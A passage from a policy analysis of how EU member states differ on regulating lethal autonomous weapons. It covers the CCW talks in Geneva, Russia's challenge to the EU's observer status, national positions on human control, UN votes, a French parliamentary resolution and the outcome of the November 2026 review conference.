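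Even so, this rule is legally binding, unlike every EU statement in Geneva. The Commission may not finance an excluded project, whatever a government thinks of the policy, and the EU's Court of Justice can enforce the regulation. The rule also shows that the member states could accept the words "meaningful human control" in a binding text, at least when it applied only to a limited fund and did not restrict their own arms programmes.

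The exclusion need not conflict with the Parliament's request in January 2026 that the Fund support artificial intelligence for autonomous drones. Navigation software would be eligible. A drone that attacks people would also be eligible if its operator could keep meaningful control over the choice of targets.

### Russia and the EU's right to speak

The EU's observer status in the CCW also weakens its statements. In 2023 Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the parties held their whole annual meeting informally for the first time. They negotiated the outcome document behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Russia's conditions forced another informal meeting in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) links these procedural fights to the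 apparent difficulty of finding a country willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

The dispute returned on 12 and 13 November 2026, at two smaller CCW meetings on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war. Løvold reported that Russia would agree to the agenda only on three conditions: observers would speak only in one segment at the end of the day, they would speak "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole segment would stop if any party complained that an observer had broken these rules. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

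The conditions would have affected every observer, including campaign groups, but Russia's complaint was about the EU. Russia's representative accused the EU of having "continued to abuse its status as an observer" to politicise the discussion. In recent years the EU had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine, and in the 2025 paper it condemned Russia's use of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A convention on conventional weapons is an obvious place to raise the use of such weapons, even if doing so is political.

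Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, said Russia's conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other member states argued that letting one delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the conference president. The United States and Panama objected too, and the United Kingdom said giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied they had nothing to add.

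Despite these objections, Russia also blocked the agenda of the review conference on its first day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference still took up autonomous weapons that week and that delegates worked on the final text in a closed meeting. He mentions no lasting settlement of the observers' rights, so Russia may well raise the same objection when the talks resume.

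Russia cannot keep the content of an EU statement out of the meeting this way, because the conditions applied only to observers and all 27 member states are parties to the convention. Ireland could have read out the EU's text in its own speaking time, and the other members could have repeated it. Unlike the EU, member states can also refuse to accept a weak draft.

But a member state has to want to do this. If the EU's representative cannot speak, a government that prefers its own proposal can use its speaking time to promote that instead. A Council decision would give it less room to do so, because it would have to uphold the agreed position whether or not the EU could speak.

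## Where the member states disagree

The member states' proposals differ on which weapons the rules should cover and on whether the rules should be legally binding. A government could be strict on only one of these points, supporting a binding treaty that prohibits almost nothing or a non-binding declaration against every weapon that picks its own targets.

Politicians often conflate the question of how much to outlaw with whether new law is necessary. In July 2026 Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from President Macron's party, told the French parliament's foreign affairs committee that about twenty states, including Austria and Mexico, wanted an immediate ban. He said the United States thought existing humanitarian law was enough, and France, Germany, Britain and Japan stood in between (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2026). This grouping places Austria by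 how much it wants to outlaw, but the United States by whether it thinks new law is necessary. France can take a middle position on how much to outlaw and still want a treaty. Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, lists it with Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain among the members that have supported a binding instrument (Pribetich (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes*).

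### France and Germany

In November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration to the GGE. Governments would affirm that humans make the final decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over their weapons, and a code of conduct could follow. Governments could have agreed on such a declaration before defining LAWS.

By 2022 the two governments had moved to a two-tier approach, which they set out in a paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions by keeping people responsible for them, ensuring appropriate human control and reducing the risks of their use.

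The first tier is narrow. A soldier who launches a drone and sets its search area has exercised some control, so the drone does not operate "completely" outside human control. Nearly all practical restrictions would therefore have to come from the second tier.

France draws a similar line in its own doctrine, following an opinion that its defence ethics committee gave in April 2021. It rejects fully autonomous weapons, which can change the limits of their own use or attack without human approval. It accepts weapons that integrate some autonomy, as long as people define in advance the situations in which they may operate and keep the final decision to attack. (The French abbreviation for the weapons it rejects, SALA, is also the usual French translation of LAWS, so a French speaker who opposes "SALA" may be opposing much less than an English speaker would assume.)

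Pribetich finds this distinction too formal and too easy to get round. He argues that states will build weapons that sit just below any legal or technical threshold and can switch quickly to more autonomy in a war. This is a good objection, since the switch could be a software setting. He compares such states to countries that stop just short of a nuclear weapon, although he admits the analogy is imperfect.

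French politicians also disagree about how much control people must keep. Constance Le Grip, from Macron's party, wanted the parliament to ask for "appropriate" control, which she described as France's long-standing position in Geneva. Under this approach, how much control is needed, and when, depends on the weapon and the mission. Control includes advance work such as checking the data, evaluating the system and limiting where and when it operates. Stricter control at this stage allows more autonomy later. Pribetich preferred "effective" control, by which he means that a person understands the system well enough, can spot its errors, and has the time, means and authority to stop it.

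### Austria and the others

Austria has long wanted a treaty. In August 2018, two weeks before the European Parliament's resolution, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW parties negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of autonomous weapons. The Parliament then asked for something close to this.

Support for negotiating a treaty was already wider than support for a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (November 2018) put the number of states in favour of a ban at 26, but described a majority as ready to negotiate a treaty. Only a handful, including Russia and the United States, were still resisting, though under the consensus practice that was enough to block negotiations.

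Austria therefore also worked outside Geneva. In April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna. Aurélien Saintoul, a left-wing French deputy who attended, recalled that it brought together dozens of countries and many campaign groups. That autumn Austria put forward a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee with 27 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It also stayed active in the GGE. Only Russia spoke more often at the March 2026 session, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions.

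In the same tally, Ireland, France, Italy, Sweden and Spain each spoke at least five times, while Poland and the Baltic states are not listed among the frequent speakers. As chair of the GGE since 2024, the Netherlands led the drafting of the text that others wanted to negotiate on, which gave it influence over the wording but also a reason to keep quiet about its own preferences.

### A drone that loses its link

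Suppose a soldier sends a drone to look for enemy armoured vehicles along a stretch of road. Jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone then picks a vehicle by itself and destroys it.

Under the EPP's 2018 definition, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because it has not rewritten its own logic, abandoned its task or changed its rules of engagement. It would fail the EPP's test of human control, since nobody could call off the attack after the link went down, but failing that test would not make it an autonomous weapon under the definition.

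The Parliament's wording leads to a different answer. It defines LAWS as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets, and the soldier chose only a road and a type of vehicle. Most supporters of the resolution would presumably want to ban the drone. A government that wanted to keep it could argue that a short road, a time limit and a narrow list of targets amount to meaningful control, and the resolution would not settle the dispute.

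Whether France would accept the drone depends on what counts as the final decision to attack. If someone must approve the specific vehicle as a target, the drone is fully autonomous and France rejects it. The drone also fails Pribetich's test of effective control, because the soldier could not intervene. But on Le Grip's account of appropriate control, careful testing and tight limits beforehand can justify more autonomy later. The order to launch might then count as the final decision, and the drone would be an acceptable weapon with some autonomy.

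In Austria's view, the drone performed both critical functions, so the proposed treaty should cover weapons like it. Whether the treaty would forbid the drone again depends on what "meaningful" requires, but negotiators would have to define the term in the treaty, and the states that joined would be legally bound by that definition.

If the soldier marks the vehicle on a screen just before the link fails, and the drone only steers itself to the target, the strike would probably be allowed under all four views. The drone is then much like a guided missile, which Pribetich puts among the weapons France accepts. The member states therefore disagree mostly about drones that lose contact before anyone has chosen a target, and there could be many of these in a war with heavy jamming.

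### Votes and joint statements

General Assembly votes roughly show how far EU members diverge. For comparison, the table includes a broader resolution from late 2025 on military artificial intelligence.

| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining | EU members that abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | None |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania |
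| Military artificial intelligence, late 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | None |

No EU member voted against any of the three. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists each country's vote for 2024, and the 2025 figures come from the United Nations.

The United States and Britain voted for the 2024 resolution, but their votes were not calls for a treaty. So the 22 EU members that voted yes may have agreed with Austria only that more talks would be useful.

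The five member states that abstained all lie on the EU's eastern edge, and Ukraine abstained too. Human Rights Watch points out that many of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained have invested heavily in military artificial intelligence. That cannot be the whole explanation, because France and the United States have done the same and voted in favour. Fear of Russia seems a more likely reason. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, citing the Russian threat. But Finland left it as well, and it voted for the 2024 resolution despite its long border with Russia. Some of the five may have abstained because they disliked the new consultations in New York and wanted to keep the subject in Geneva.

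*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by Stop Killer Robots, covers the First Committee's vote of October 2026. Only two more states voted in favour than in November 2024, when 161 did. An increase that small cannot show whether the five had come to support the resolution, since other states may have changed their votes in either direction.

Joint statements in Geneva are more demanding than these resolutions. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The number rose to 44 in a working paper that November and to 47 at the GGE's last session in 2026. Automated Decision Research counts 76 countries by including individual statements and those of other groups, such as the African states. Seventy of the 76 are CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

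The 76 states endorsed a text as a starting point, and some of them had not explicitly supported a legal instrument. Automated Decision Research separately counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument.

Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, Stop Killer Robots published a third figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, described the 98 more loosely, as states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. The figure is lower than 130, perhaps because the 130 includes countries outside the CCW and statements going back years. If all 98 belong to the convention, they are still about three quarters of its parties.

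Even if all 27 EU members were among the 98, one might want to prohibit the drone on the road and another might want to regulate it. A government that is "open to" a protocol can also still refuse it.

### The French parliamentary report

In May 2026, Pribetich and his Socialist colleagues tabled a resolution to get France to press for both a treaty and a common EU position. It called on the EU institutions to address the need for treaty negotiations and asked the French government to put the subject on the institutions' agenda. It also called for negotiations in the CCW and a conference of like-minded states.

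The European affairs committee examined the resolution on 17 June. Le Grip asked her colleagues to delete the paragraph addressed to the EU institutions. Pribetich proposed a more precise version, which called on the Council to draw up a common position, but the committee voted for the deletion and his amendment lapsed. The committee then also deleted the request to the French government. After that, only the resolution's title still mentioned a common European position. Le Grip had proposed changing the title too, but withdrew that amendment.

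Le Grip argued in the debate that Pribetich's version did not respect the Council's powers under the EU treaties. Her argument is hard to reconcile with Article 29 and the Council's 2011 decision on biological weapons. Saintoul objected that the EU already takes common positions on arms, for instance on embargoes. He also complained that Le Grip had won with far-right votes.

Her written explanation was more persuasive. She wrote that a binding instrument has to come from a forum that includes all the powers concerned, and that the CCW is the most suitable one. But a common position would not compete with the CCW, since EU members would defend that position there.

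Jordan Guitton of the far-right Rassemblement national opposed any common European position. He wanted French diplomats to lead the negotiations and said that a single European interest drowns the interests of 27 nations. Saintoul and Guitton both pointed out that Le Grip's party, which does not oppose European defence in general, was now defending national sovereignty.

The deputies also argued about what to do if the Geneva talks fail. Le Grip warned that a conference of like-minded states would start a parallel process and that a treaty without the main military powers would have limited reach. Pribetich answered that thirteen years of talks had not produced the unanimity needed to open negotiations, so willing states should go ahead. Saintoul called France's insistence on the CCW hypocritical, given that Russia blocks all progress there. The committee kept the call for a conference.

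Pribetich also believes that a treaty can influence states that never join it, by changing what companies build and how armies plan. One of his examples is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which is now awkward because the countries leaving the ban are EU members.

The resolution went to the foreign affairs committee on 15 July, where Ledoux worried that an ambitious treaty would attract only the states that already agreed with it and leave them at a disadvantage. Pribetich did not really answer him. He said deputies were not negotiators and their vote would only indicate to the government what parliament wanted. Michel Guiniot, for the Rassemblement national, supported the text but regretted that it diluted the French position in a European doctrine.

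The committee adopted two changes by the rapporteur, Pribetich, neither of which restored the request to the Council. *Amendement N° AE18* (2026) replaced a reference to the Geneva draft of May 2025 with one to the version of 5 June 2026. *Amendement N° AE20* (2026) limited the title to lethal weapons so that the resolution would not cover non-lethal or support equipment.

The June text also includes a request that the French government publicly clarify its position on autonomy in lethal weapons. Pribetich had listed France as a supporter of a binding instrument, but he evidently still wanted to know what terms France would accept.

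### The review conference

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW parties had to agree on a new one at their review conference in November. Løvold reported that a committee chair proposed concluding treaty talks by 2028. The United States suggested a five-year path to a non-binding agreement instead, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) in The Science Diplomat. Russia also resisted binding rules.

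AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. On 21 November the parties agreed to give experts two years to draw up international rules and to decide later whether the rules will be binding. This compromise roughly follows the timetable that supporters of a treaty wanted, without committing opponents to one.

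CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. All three are outside the EU, so disagreement among EU members is probably not the reason the mandate lacks legal force. A common EU position would have needed to change the US and Russian positions, and it is not obvious how.

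The compromise also let EU members avoid a difficult choice. Austria could treat the new mandate as a step towards a treaty, and France could welcome further work in its preferred forum. The five members that abstained in 2024 did not have to say whether they would accept binding rules.
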